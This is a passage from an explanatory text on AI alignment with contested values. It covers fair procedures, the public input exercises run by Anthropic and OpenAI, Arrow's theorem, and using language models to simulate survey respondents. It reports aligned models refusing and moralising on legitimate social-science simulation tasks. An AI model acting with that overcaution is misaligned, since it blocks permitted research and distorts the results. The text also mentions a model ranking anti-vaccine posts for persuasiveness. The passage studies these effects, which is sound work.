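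Gabriel applied this idea to AI by asking which principles for AI people could agree on if they treated one another as free and equal and kept their other beliefs. He thought it was a mistake to look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Each of the leading Western theories either has implications that strike most people as wrong or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory couldn't expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably disagree.

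### Consensus, a veil and a vote

Gabriel considered three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. One person may support a right to protection from violence because she thinks life is sacred, and another because she thinks the right makes everyone better off. A developer could look for a consensus within each country, but Gabriel gave three reasons to look for a global one. A society may widely support an oppressive practice, decent societies still conflict over what is right, and AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide by country.

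His main candidate was human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But like Gert's rules, the most widely accepted rights are mostly prohibitions, which give an assistant little guidance. Rights to goods such as healthcare and education would give it more, but fewer people accept them. The parent's question is hard to answer even with the most widely accepted rights. Nearly everyone agrees that her son has a right to protection from violence, but people disagree about whether a smack is violence.

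Gabriel cites a survey of 84 published codes of AI ethics. The codes converged on five principles, including fairness, privacy and avoiding harm, but interpreted them very differently. Companies had produced the largest share of the codes, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to talk of a consensus.

Rawls imagined another process, in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or place in society and so can't favour themselves. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the parent or the six-year-old would have to consider smacking from both sides. Gabriel suggested that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thought they might want to keep opportunities for human control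 and insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people.

Nobody has actually consented to an imaginary agreement. Two philosophers could run the same thought experiment and disagree about whether someone who might turn out to be the child would accept a light smack as part of a good upbringing. A parent whose faith calls for firm discipline may also ask why she should set her faith aside. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest that impartial deliberation could help people identify principles and also guide an AI's own moral reasoning. Having an AI do this would be efficient, but it would move the decision even further from the people it affects.

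The remaining process combines people's actual views. A system could do this continuously by collecting their preferences, but these are often inconsistent and change with the wording of a question. Gabriel was more hopeful about democratic methods, in which people discuss and vote on an AI's basic principles and leave the details to others. A vote can make principles legitimate as well as justified, because people have actively endorsed them.

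### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop this approach in *A Matter of Principle?*, where they argue that the proper target of alignment is whatever principles a fair process produces. They reject two familiar targets, the user's intentions and the trio of "helpful, honest and harmless". They say both give too little guidance to a system that affects several parties in many settings, and both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's behavior to the people it affects, who may not share the same values.

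On this account, an assistant could carry out the parent's intentions perfectly and still be misaligned, if nobody could justify its advice to her son. In a talk on the same work, Gabriel said the account would identify ways of losing alignment that people had not fully appreciated, and would produce principles that vary with context. For example, a school's assistant might owe children something different from what an assistant that a parent uses at home owes them.

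People's claims also differ in strength. The boy's claim not to be hurt seems stronger than a stranger's claim to have his opinion of smacking represented. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's work, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. It argues for some randomness in automated decisions, and a weighted lottery is one way to give weaker claims a chance. A lottery suits decisions about who gets a scarce good, such as a job interview, much better than it suits advice to parents. Someone also has to judge how strong each claim is. A parent who thinks families should decide how to raise their children will give her own claim more weight than a children's charity would.

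The question is better framed in terms of claims than preferences. An ordinary vote counts anyone's preference, however little the issue affects them. A claim needs a reason behind it, and people can have a claim without being users. But the account still depends on finding a fair way to handle claims, and companies have run most of the practical experiments so far.

### What happened when companies asked the public

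In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults which rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants used Pol.is to vote on proposed rules and could also add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared that model with one trained on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

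The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well as the other model on tests of language and mathematics, showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, and reflected similar political views. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

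Anthropic and its partner kept much of the control over the process. They decided who could take part, wrote the first statements, removed ones they considered irrelevant or hateful, and reworded the rest for training. They also left out statements that split participants into opposing camps, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights. This was a sensible way to write a constitution that most people would accept, but it excluded the questions where a fair procedure was most needed.

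OpenAI ran a larger international exercise on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. They did not read the Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 requests on subjects people might disagree about, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking.

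OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an automated system each looked for changes that would bring the Spec closer to people's views, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which ones to adopt.

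The 80% figure is weaker evidence of agreement with the Spec than it seems. If it counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would have scored 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's ability to predict what people like rather than people's support for the document.

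The public's influence on the text was modest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rule on political content, so that models may write persuasive material for a broad audience whatever the topic. Many participants also made a more significant request, that models write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported.

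Like Anthropic, OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. It said in advance that it was less likely to adopt changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. It also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. The exercise was therefore a consultation, with the final decision left to OpenAI.

OpenAI has kept the idea but done less with it since. In March 2026, its *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism in which the company was investing. But the company's *Model Release Notes* (2026) credit the exercise with improvements only in the September 2025 revision. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 revisions cover matters such as mental health, teenagers and false premises, and do not credit any new public exercise.

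### How the companies' own rules handle contested questions

Most of what a model does with the parent's question therefore still depends on rules that company staff wrote. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the assistant should follow the evidence on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if someone asks whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that these are wrong.

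OpenAI says that when views differ, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each significant view, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI doesn't explain there what to do when a popular view has little evidence behind it. It does rule out refusing to discuss a polarising topic because, as Fisher and colleagues also argue, refusing implicitly endorses the status quo.

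OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody outside the company can change the "root" rules, which include the ban on political content designed to manipulate a specific person or group. The rule about objectivity ranks much lower, so businesses and users can usually switch it off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model argues against the policy when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI concedes that this user may not know about the instruction. In ChatGPT itself, the company bans outside customisation that would keep users from forming informed opinions.

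OpenAI is fairly open about the judgement involved. It writes that its approach to objectivity "may be controversial", because the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. It also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of the Spec's goals, though a public assembly might not have chosen that goal.

These rules leave the parent's question open. If smacking is an ordinary moral question, the assistant should explain the different views without taking sides. But OpenAI also forbids its models to facilitate child abuse. Which rule applies depends on whether smacking is abuse, which is what people disagree about.

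Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on fixed rules and more on explaining the company's reasons, so that the model can use judgement in new cases. Anthropic asks Claude to treat ethics as an open subject rather than assume one moral theory. On political questions, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. This reticence is meant for disputes where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Claude should still speak plainly when the evidence is clear.

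Both companies thus ask their models to hold back on disputed values, but not on facts or the worst wrongs. This is a substantive position, because campaigners who regard abortion as murder, or the denial of abortion as a grave violation of women's rights, will not accept that models should hold back on it. The documents make the position public, so campaigners can see it and object to it.

Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it, either. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against published specifications, using models as judges. When a company's own model was the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Spec 79% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored lower on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Companies have since replaced these models, but if the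 public won a change to a specification, it would still have to check whether the models had changed too.

### Three voters and no winner

Suppose a company let the public vote on how its assistant should handle questions about smacking, and there were three voters. The assistant could list smacking among the options, advise against it, or decline to give advice on punishment.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
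|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | List it | Advise against | Decline |
| **Ben** | Advise against | Decline | List it |
| **Chloe** | Decline | List it | Advise against |

All three rankings are reasonable. Ana accepts smacking but would rather have advice she disagrees with than none. Ben thinks smacking is harmful and would rather get no advice than see it listed. Chloe thinks a machine shouldn't advise on discipline at all, but if it must, she wants it to leave the choice to parents.

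Ana and Chloe prefer listing smacking to advising against it, so listing wins by two votes to one. Advising against it beats declining by the same margin, with Ana and Ben in favour, and declining beats listing, with Ben and Chloe in favour. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent.

The company could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option. If the first vote is between listing and advising against, listing wins and then loses to declining. If the first vote is between advising against and declining, advising against wins and then loses to listing. If the first vote is between declining and listing, declining wins and then loses to advising against. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the result, even if no voter's preferences change.

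The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is part of a general problem. His theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking without cycles. When there are at least two voters, and a finite number of them, no rule of this kind can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
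- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. Borda count, the rule that ordinary reward models roughly follow, always produces a ranking but breaks the second condition. If each option gets two points for a first place and one for a second, the three options tie on three points each. If Ben then decides he would rather have smacking listed than get no advice, listing it rises to four points, while advising against it stays at three. Listing it now beats advising against it, although nobody has changed their mind about which of those two is better.

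Arrow's theorem implies that a rule has to fail for some possible set of rankings, not for every one, so it doesn't show that democratic alignment is impossible, though people sometimes read it that way. If three voters each ranked three options at random, majority voting would produce a cycle only about 6% of the time (in 12 of the 216 combinations). It can't produce a cycle if the options lie on a single scale, everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, and the number of voters is odd. A vote on how strongly to warn parents against smacking might meet these conditions.

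The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. A company could instead ask people how much better they think one option is than another, but it would then have to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. The theorem does not affect principles that everyone already accepts, such as a ban on advising parents to beat their children.

It does show that a company can't present the result of a vote as simply what the public wants. When people disagree in the way Ana, Ben and Chloe do, the result depends partly on the voting rule, which somebody chose. Gabriel took a practical lesson from the economist Amartya Sen, who doubted there would ever be a perfect system for turning individual values into collective ones. On this view, designing the rules is an art, and some designs are still better than others.

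### Who chooses the process?

Besides choosing a voting rule, a company has to decide who votes and what they vote on. Anthropic's experiment included only Americans, and OpenAI's only people who could read English, although both companies sell their models in many other countries. Neither included children as young as six. A company could invite all adults, only parents, or only people who work with children, and these groups might well give different answers about smacking. OpenAI also selected the requests and generated the responses that people ranked, so participants could rank a response low but couldn't add one that was missing.

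People could vote on these matters too, but they would need a rule for that vote, and then a rule for choosing that rule. Gabriel acknowledged this risk of a regress. It resembles the problem Estlund found in Rawls, because a procedure can't give itself authority. Somebody has to defend the first step with a moral view, such as that everyone a decision affects deserves a say in it.

One way to stop the regress is to use a process that societies already have. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) argues for a "law-first approach" to alignment. An advantage of laws in a democracy is that people can vote for the legislators who make them and can campaign to change the laws. If the parent's country banned smacking, the assistant would have a public reason to advise against it. But a law that permits smacking doesn't settle whether an assistant should recommend it, and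 most of what people ask an assistant about is legal. Some laws are also unjust, and many governments don't hold free elections.

An unjust law illustrates the more general objection that a fair process can produce a bad result. Rawls distinguished cases like gambling from cases like criminal trials. When people gamble on fair terms, whatever distribution of money results is fair, because there is no other standard for who should win. A trial does have another standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so it can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

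Some choices about an assistant are like the gamble. If people vote on whether it should give short or long answers by default, the vote largely settles which is right. Advice about hitting children is more like the trial, because the boy can suffer harm whatever the voters decided. A fair vote among parents a century ago might have approved of hitting children with a belt. Gabriel warned that history has many examples of serious injustice that people at the time found acceptable, and that tying AI too closely to present-day morality would be a mistake.

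OpenAI's exercise contained a small case of this kind. Participants considered each request on its own, and a single message written to persuade one voter may look harmless. The company worried about what would happen if people could produce millions of them. If the company was right, it protected the public from a mistake by overruling the participants. But then its own judgement about good and bad content decided the outcome, and the procedure had not replaced that judgement.

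A developer can set limits in advance and let people decide everything within them. Human rights are an obvious source of limits because they have wide support and protect people who are outvoted. Many constitutional democracies work this way. But the limits are values too, so alignment by procedure still requires people to agree on some values. Where they don't, as with lightly smacking a child, they also dispute whether the question should be put to a vote at all.

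### Can people agree on a procedure when they can't agree on values?

Defenders of fair procedures can admit that a procedure rests on values but reply that it needs fewer of them. Supporters and opponents of a smacking ban may never persuade each other, yet both may accept the result of a referendum for different reasons. One may believe in democracy on principle, while the other thinks that elections are better than endless conflict. This kind of overlapping consensus on a procedure may be easier to reach than agreement on the disputed question itself.

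Experience outside AI partly supports this reply. People regularly accept court judgments and election results they dislike, but usually when they had a chance to argue their case, can see how the decision was made, and may win next time. They are also more willing to lose over a tax rate than over something they regard as assault. Procedures should therefore work best for an assistant's ordinary defaults, and less well for questions that one side thinks cannot legitimately be put to a vote.

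The public exercises so far offer little evidence either way. Both mainly kept views that participants shared, so few people had to accept defeat on a question they cared about. OpenAI recognised that legitimacy was a weak point because automated steps in the process can be hard to interpret. In a better test, supporters and opponents of smacking would agree on the participants, questions and voting rule before anyone knew the outcome. The company would commit to the result within published limits, and researchers would then ask the losing side whether it still accepted the process.

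## What do social scientists need from a model's alignment?

A fair procedure might settle how an assistant should talk to the parent, but the result wouldn't necessarily suit a scientist, a legislator or a novelist. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that good conduct in a conversation depends on its purpose, so no single standard applies to everything a model says.

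They start from four rules of the philosopher Paul Grice. A good speaker says as much as necessary and no more, says only what she has grounds to believe, keeps to the point and speaks clearly. These rules apply almost everywhere, but how to follow them depends on the setting. In science, people talk in order to explain, predict or control things, so they should be accurate and keep facts apart from opinions. In public debate, people have to cooperate despite their differences, so they should be civil and at least avoid insults and threats. In creative work, originality matters more than truth, so a character in a story may give a parent terrible advice.

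Dividing conversation into domains makes the target of alignment more precise, but people still disagree about the norms within each domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that liberal theories of democracy put few limits on acceptable speech, while republican theories, which stress the common good, put more. Scientific standards involve values too. Regulators who demand a lot of evidence before calling a chemical toxic will rarely condemn a safe product but will leave consumers exposed to more harmful ones.

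Kasirzadeh and Gabriel left social science out of their account. Social science is a good test of their idea because a social scientist may need a model to do what an assistant should avoid.

### When a good assistant is a bad respondent

Suppose a political scientist wants to know how people who smack their children will react to a proposed ban on smacking, so she asks a model to answer as one of them. If many of these people believe that children who are never smacked turn into criminals, the model should express that belief too. A reply that gently corrected the belief would help a real parent, but the researcher would learn nothing from it about the voters she is studying.

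In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) apply Askell and colleagues' criteria of "helpful, honest, and harmless" to social science. They argue that a model is helpful to social scientists when it accurately reflects a group's prejudice and misinformation, and that training which removes them can do harm. If simulated landlords never expressed hostility to Muslims, for example, a study might conclude that housing discrimination was rare.

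A simulated respondent resembles a character in a novel in that nobody takes its statements for the model's advice, but researchers need it to match real people. This makes the target of alignment look unusually factual, since the model should say what the group would say. Contested choices remain, because somebody must choose the group and somebody must decide who may use a model that imitates prejudice convincingly. The ability to predict people's reactions can also help someone choose the most effective propaganda. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, describes a test of whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination, which a model might do even if it refuses to write such posts.

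Medicine has a similar split. A simulated patient for training doctors should misremember a dose or distrust a vaccine if real patients do, while an assistant for patients should correct the mistake. But patients also differ on questions that facts alone don't settle, such as how much discomfort a longer life is worth. The VITAL benchmark tests how well models represent people's differing values on health questions.

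### Silicon sampling and algorithmic fidelity

Using a language model to simulate the answers of survey respondents is called silicon sampling. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model with little alignment training. A researcher takes the details of real survey participants, such as age, sex and party, and turns each set into a short first-person description. The model continues the description with an answer, and the researcher combines the results:

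predicted share = sum of (share of people with a description × model's probability of the answer after it)

If 30% of adults are grandparents, and smacking is accepted in 60% of the model's answers as a grandparent and 40% of its answers as anyone else, the predicted share of adults who accept smacking is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46%.

The method depends on algorithmic fidelity, which is how closely the patterns of attitudes in a model mirror those in real human groups. Argyle and colleagues assumed that a model contains many distributions of opinion, and that the right description can pick one of them out. They did not claim that a model could simulate a particular individual. They proposed four criteria, which Lyman and colleagues apply as follows:

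- The answer reads like a person's, without comments from an AI assistant.
- It fits the description that the model received.
- It makes sense and completes the task.
- Across many answers, the views vary as much as they do among people.

Early results were promising. *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, reports that GPT-3's simulated votes in American elections correlated with real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, though the method failed for independents. That failure is understandable, because most of the information a model uses to predict a person's vote comes from their party affiliation, which independents lack.

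### Testing base and aligned models

GPT-3 came before most of today's alignment training, so Lyman and colleagues tested how that training affects fidelity by comparing base and aligned versions of six open models: two sizes each of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, and two models from Mistral. The first of their two studies checked whether the models would do the task at all. A typical prompt told the model that it was a Democrat who disliked Republicans and asked it to complete a sentence giving its opinion of Republicans. Other prompts concerned gender, race, religion, sexuality and, as a control, favourite colours. A third of the prompts specified liking, a third disliking and a third neither.

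GPT-4o classified the 12 models' 5,400 answers. Because aligned models are trained to follow instructions, Lyman and colleagues also tried telling them to complete the sentence, and then to do so without editorialising or responding as an AI assistant.

| Behaviour | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused** | 2% | Up to about 20%, depending on the prompt |
| **Moralised** | About 1% | About 40% with the base models' prompt |
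| **Spoke as an AI assistant** | Under 1% | Up to two-thirds, and almost a quarter with the fullest instructions |
| **Said something negative** | About a third | About 9% with the fullest instructions |

Base models gave negative answers a third of the time, matching the third of prompts that called for dislike. If all the aligned models' negative answers came from those prompts, they expressed the requested dislike only about 27% of the time (9 out of 33). Base models also gave an opinion 13 percentage points more often than aligned models, and nearly 80% of their answers agreed with the attitude in the prompt, almost 20 points more. The fuller instructions reduced the assistant-like comments but increased refusals.

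These gaps varied by topic in ways that are hard to guess. They almost disappeared for political parties, at least in how often models gave an opinion and stuck to it, but were among the largest for favourite colours, even though no developer was trying to protect people based on the colours they like. When Lyman and colleagues asked about cargo shorts instead of groups of people, aligned models did slightly better than base ones.

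The second study compared the models with people. In earlier research, 1,322 Americans had each written four words describing Democrats and four describing Republicans. Lyman and colleagues gave every model each participant's ideology, party, social and economic status, age and sex, and asked for the same two lists.

This time almost no model refused, and the aligned models were usually better at the task. Four of the six aligned models wrote four words and stopped, while five of the base models wrote four words and then kept going, sometimes writing another question. The smaller Gemma model usually gave only one word in both its base and aligned versions, so the researchers dropped it from the analysis.

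GPT-4o classified the lists by tone and by whether they mentioned personal traits, policies or social groups. Aligned models referred to social groups less often than base models, which brought them closer to the human participants. But they overcorrected the base models' tone, becoming too positive and not negative enough. They also matched the participants less closely than the base models did in how extreme their words were. Both the human participants and the base models used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. Alignment greatly reduced that difference. A developer testing for political neutrality might count this as a success, but it is an error for someone studying how Americans see the two parties.

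Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is better for every purpose. Even two tasks that both concerned attitudes to social groups differed in which kind followed the request more reliably. Their models date from 2023 and 2024 and their prompts were deliberately simple, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. In the second study, they found only limited agreement between people and either kind of model, though they warn against judging the whole method by that result. Researchers can't repeat the comparison on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the base versions.

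### Why alignment changes the answers

One reason for these differences is calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives something a probability of 70%, it is right about 70% of the time. Base models are fairly well calibrated to their training text, but alignment weakens this, so researchers can infer less from an answer's probability about how common that answer is. Even perfect calibration to text wouldn't make a model match the public, because, for example, parents who write about discipline online may differ from parents who don't.

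Alignment also makes answers less varied, in line with the broader evidence on narrowing, so a hundred simulated grandparents may all give much the same answer. Yet Lyman and colleagues cite evidence that aligned models are less consistent on sensitive subjects, where a small change of wording can turn an answer into a refusal. These findings are compatible, because a model can give similar answers each time it gets the same prompt and still answer differently when the wording changes.

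A model's refusals depend on the person it is simulating, and even that person's favourite sports team can affect them. This makes refusals a bigger problem than they would be if they were random. Suppose 30 of 100 simulated people should express hostility to a group, but the model refuses to answer for 20 of those 30. Of the 80 answers left, 10 are hostile, so the researcher estimates hostility at 12.5% instead of 30%.

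Alignment's main benefit is that models follow instructions better. They keep to a format, and other research suggests that they can more easily play people with unusual combinations of views, such as a liberal who opposes gun control. Base models tend to revert to more typical views. Researchers studying common opinions may therefore prefer a different model from those studying people whose views are less typical.

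### Do simulated respondents match real ones?

The best evidence for simulation comes from experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 American survey experiments that tested, for example, whether a message changes people's views. GPT-4 simulated the participants under each condition. Across 476 treatment effects, its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, found that correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just remembering results. Correlations were lower for a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of pooled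 experts.

A high correlation means that the model ranks effects well, not that it gets their size right. According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If three messages changed support for the smacking ban by 2, 4 and 6 points and a model predicted 4, 8 and 12, the correlation would be perfect even though every prediction was wrong. A researcher who relied on these predictions could recruit too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from around 50% support, she needs about 610 people in each group if the change is 8 points, but about 2,450 if it is 4.

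Other tests are less encouraging. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, compared ChatGPT's answers under different personas with a national survey in which people rated how warmly they felt towards various groups. *AI-generated survey data* reports that 48% of the regression coefficients, which measure how strongly traits such as age are associated with an attitude, were wrong. Many had the wrong sign, so a researcher could conclude that older people like a group more than younger people do when they actually like it less.

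*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues on two dangers of using a model to simulate groups of people. The model can misportray a group by giving it views its members don't hold, and it can flatten a group by leaving out their disagreements. If every simulated grandparent defended smacking, the simulation would misportray the grandparents who oppose it and hide their disagreement with the others.

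Newer tests have found similar problems. In September 2026, Smith and colleagues reported in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that "digital twins", which are simulations of particular individuals, estimated American opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, by the same researchers, explains that the twins also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes another study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they copied.

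The *Nature* study, by contrast, found slightly better accuracy for Republican samples. Both results may be right, because predicting a change in opinion is a different task from predicting the opinion itself. If a message actually raises Republican support for the ban from 40% to 45%, a model that predicts a rise from 20% to 25% underestimates their support by 20 points but gets the message's effect exactly right. Errors that affect both conditions equally cancel out, which may be why simulation has done better on experiments than on opinion polls.

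Outside the United States, accuracy also depends on the group and the subject. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research from Singapore in which simulation worked better for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, gave three open models some of each Taiwanese voter's survey answers and asked them to predict the rest. The models were right 52% of the time, within 6 points of a conventional statistical model trained on people from the same population. Accuracy was 67% for attitudes to parties but only 23% for sovereignty, the central dispute in Taiwanese politics.

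Ku also found that the conventional model's predictions varied too little, though it had no alignment training. Any method that always picks the most likely answer will lose variety. If 60% of a group supports a ban, the best guess for each member is "yes", and the simulated group supports it unanimously. So researchers shouldn't blame alignment for all the lost variety. Drawing answers in proportion to their probabilities can restore some of it.

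Elections are a hard test of simulated survey data because the predictions can be checked against the actual vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated data with averages of real polls in 14 races. The simulated data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and the poll averages missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives large errors extra weight. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. The difference is also fairly small given only 14 races.

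This evidence supports using models to choose which messages to test, but not to report what a minority thinks. Training a model on real survey answers, as Jo did, can improve its predictions, but somebody still has to survey people first. The choice of model also matters. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models against an American election survey and found that the models differed widely, gave weak results for subgroups and were severely sensitive to prompt wording.

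Pew Research Center, which runs many of the surveys that simulations try to match, doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

### When the model's definition becomes the study's

Pew Research Center uses AI to help sort people's written answers into categories. Labelling texts seems safer than using AI to invent respondents, because real people wrote the texts. But a label always applies some definition of its category, and many of the categories that interest social scientists have contested definitions.

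Some political scientists, for example, define populism as the idea that a virtuous people is fighting a corrupt elite, while others define it as a political style or a way for a leader to win power. Suppose a researcher asks a model which speeches about the smacking ban are populist, but doesn't define the term. The table shows what she might find for two parties under different definitions.

| Share of speeches that are populist | First party | Second party |
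|---|---|---|
| **Any attack on an elite counts** | 30% | 15% |
| **The speech must also praise a virtuous people** | 10% | 10% |

The researcher will report that the first party is twice as populist as the second if the model uses the broad definition of populism, and that there is no difference if it uses the narrow one. The speeches are the same in both cases, so the difference in her results comes from the definition, which she may never have seen.

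Hate raises the same difficulty, and alignment can directly affect what a model labels as hateful. A model whose raters marked down anything offensive may apply the label to "People who hit their kids don't deserve them", whereas a scholar who reserves the term for attacks on ethnic or religious groups would not. Lyman and colleagues also think some alignment could stop a model from classifying or summarising very negative texts. A study of online abuse would then lose its most important cases. When researchers leave a concept undefined, the labeller ends up defining it, as Kirk and colleagues' raters did, and here the labeller is a model that a company trained for other purposes.

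Researchers usually check the model by comparing it with human coders. Lyman and colleagues did this for their own use of GPT-4o, giving three people the same instructions and 450 of the answers. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.75 among the people and 0.73 with GPT-4o included. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could replace a fourth coder for their questions, most of which are fairly easy to define, such as whether a reply mentions being an AI. For populism, high agreement would show only that the model and the coders shared a definition. Whether that definition is good is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure.

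A researcher can reduce the problem by writing the definition herself, with borderline examples, and labelling some texts under a rival definition to see whether her conclusion holds. She should also check the model's errors separately for each party. A model that is right 90% of the time could still create a false difference between the parties if most of its mistakes concerned one of them.

### Choosing a model for one study

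Lyman and colleagues recommend testing models separately for each project. For a study of how parents and grandparents view the smacking ban, the work could go as follows:

1. **Define the task.** Lyman and colleagues distinguish between expressing a particular viewpoint, producing text in a fixed format and matching the spread of attitudes in a population. This study needs yes-or-no answers and the right spread.
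2. **Choose several candidates.** They should include base and aligned versions of the same open model. An open model also stays the same, whereas a company can change or retire a closed one without notice, as Bickley points out.
3. **Check that the models do the task.** This needs no human data. The researcher gives each model a few hundred descriptions, including people who strongly favour smacking, and counts refusals, lectures and answers that contradict the description.
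4. **Ask real people.** Even a small survey shows whether the models get each group's average and spread right.
5. **Change the wording and the order of the options.** If this moves the results as much as the difference under study, the model is unsuitable.

Suppose 200 parents and 200 grandparents answer the survey, with these invented results:

| | Real people | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
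| **Usable answers** | – | 98% | 80% |
| **Parents who support the ban** | 55% | 90% | 60% |
| **Grandparents who support it** | 35% | 20% | 42% |
| **Gap between the groups** | 20 points | 70 points | 18 points |

The aligned model is easier to use but turns a moderate difference into a stereotype. The base model looks better, and some of its error may be chance, since each survey figure has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But the researcher still has to check which simulated people gave unusable answers. If most of those answers came from people who favour smacking, the base model's good match with the survey could be an accident.

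She can then use the model alongside the survey instead of in its place, as van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose. They study several ways of combining the two, and the basic idea is to measure the model's error on real people and subtract it:

corrected estimate = average prediction for a large sample + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

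With equal numbers of parents and grandparents, the base model predicts 51% support among the people surveyed. The true figure is 45%, so the prediction is 6 points too high. If the model predicts 50% for another 10,000 descriptions, subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected estimate of 44%.

The correction removes the model's average error, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the model can predict which individuals support the ban. If its yes-or-no predictions matched the group averages but were unrelated to each person's answer, the standard error would be about 40% larger than with the survey alone. Some of van Loon and Kanopka's methods adjust how much weight the predictions get, and their software helps researchers divide a budget between surveying people and generating predictions. When a model can't predict individual answers, the best use of the budget is to survey more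 people.

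## How can a model be evaluated when the values are contested?

Political scientists who count populist speeches can get different results from the same texts if they define populism differently. Claims that one model is more harmless, fair or neutral than another also depend on how those terms are defined. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) call such concepts constructs. People can't observe constructs directly, so they infer them from things they can observe, which requires assumptions.

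Even measuring height involves assumptions. Somebody has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and the source of the figures matters too. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do, so self-reported heights make the difference between the sexes look too large. Measuring the risk of reoffending requires bolder assumptions. COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system, treats a new arrest within two years as reoffending, which includes innocent people who are arrested and leaves out burglars who escape the police.

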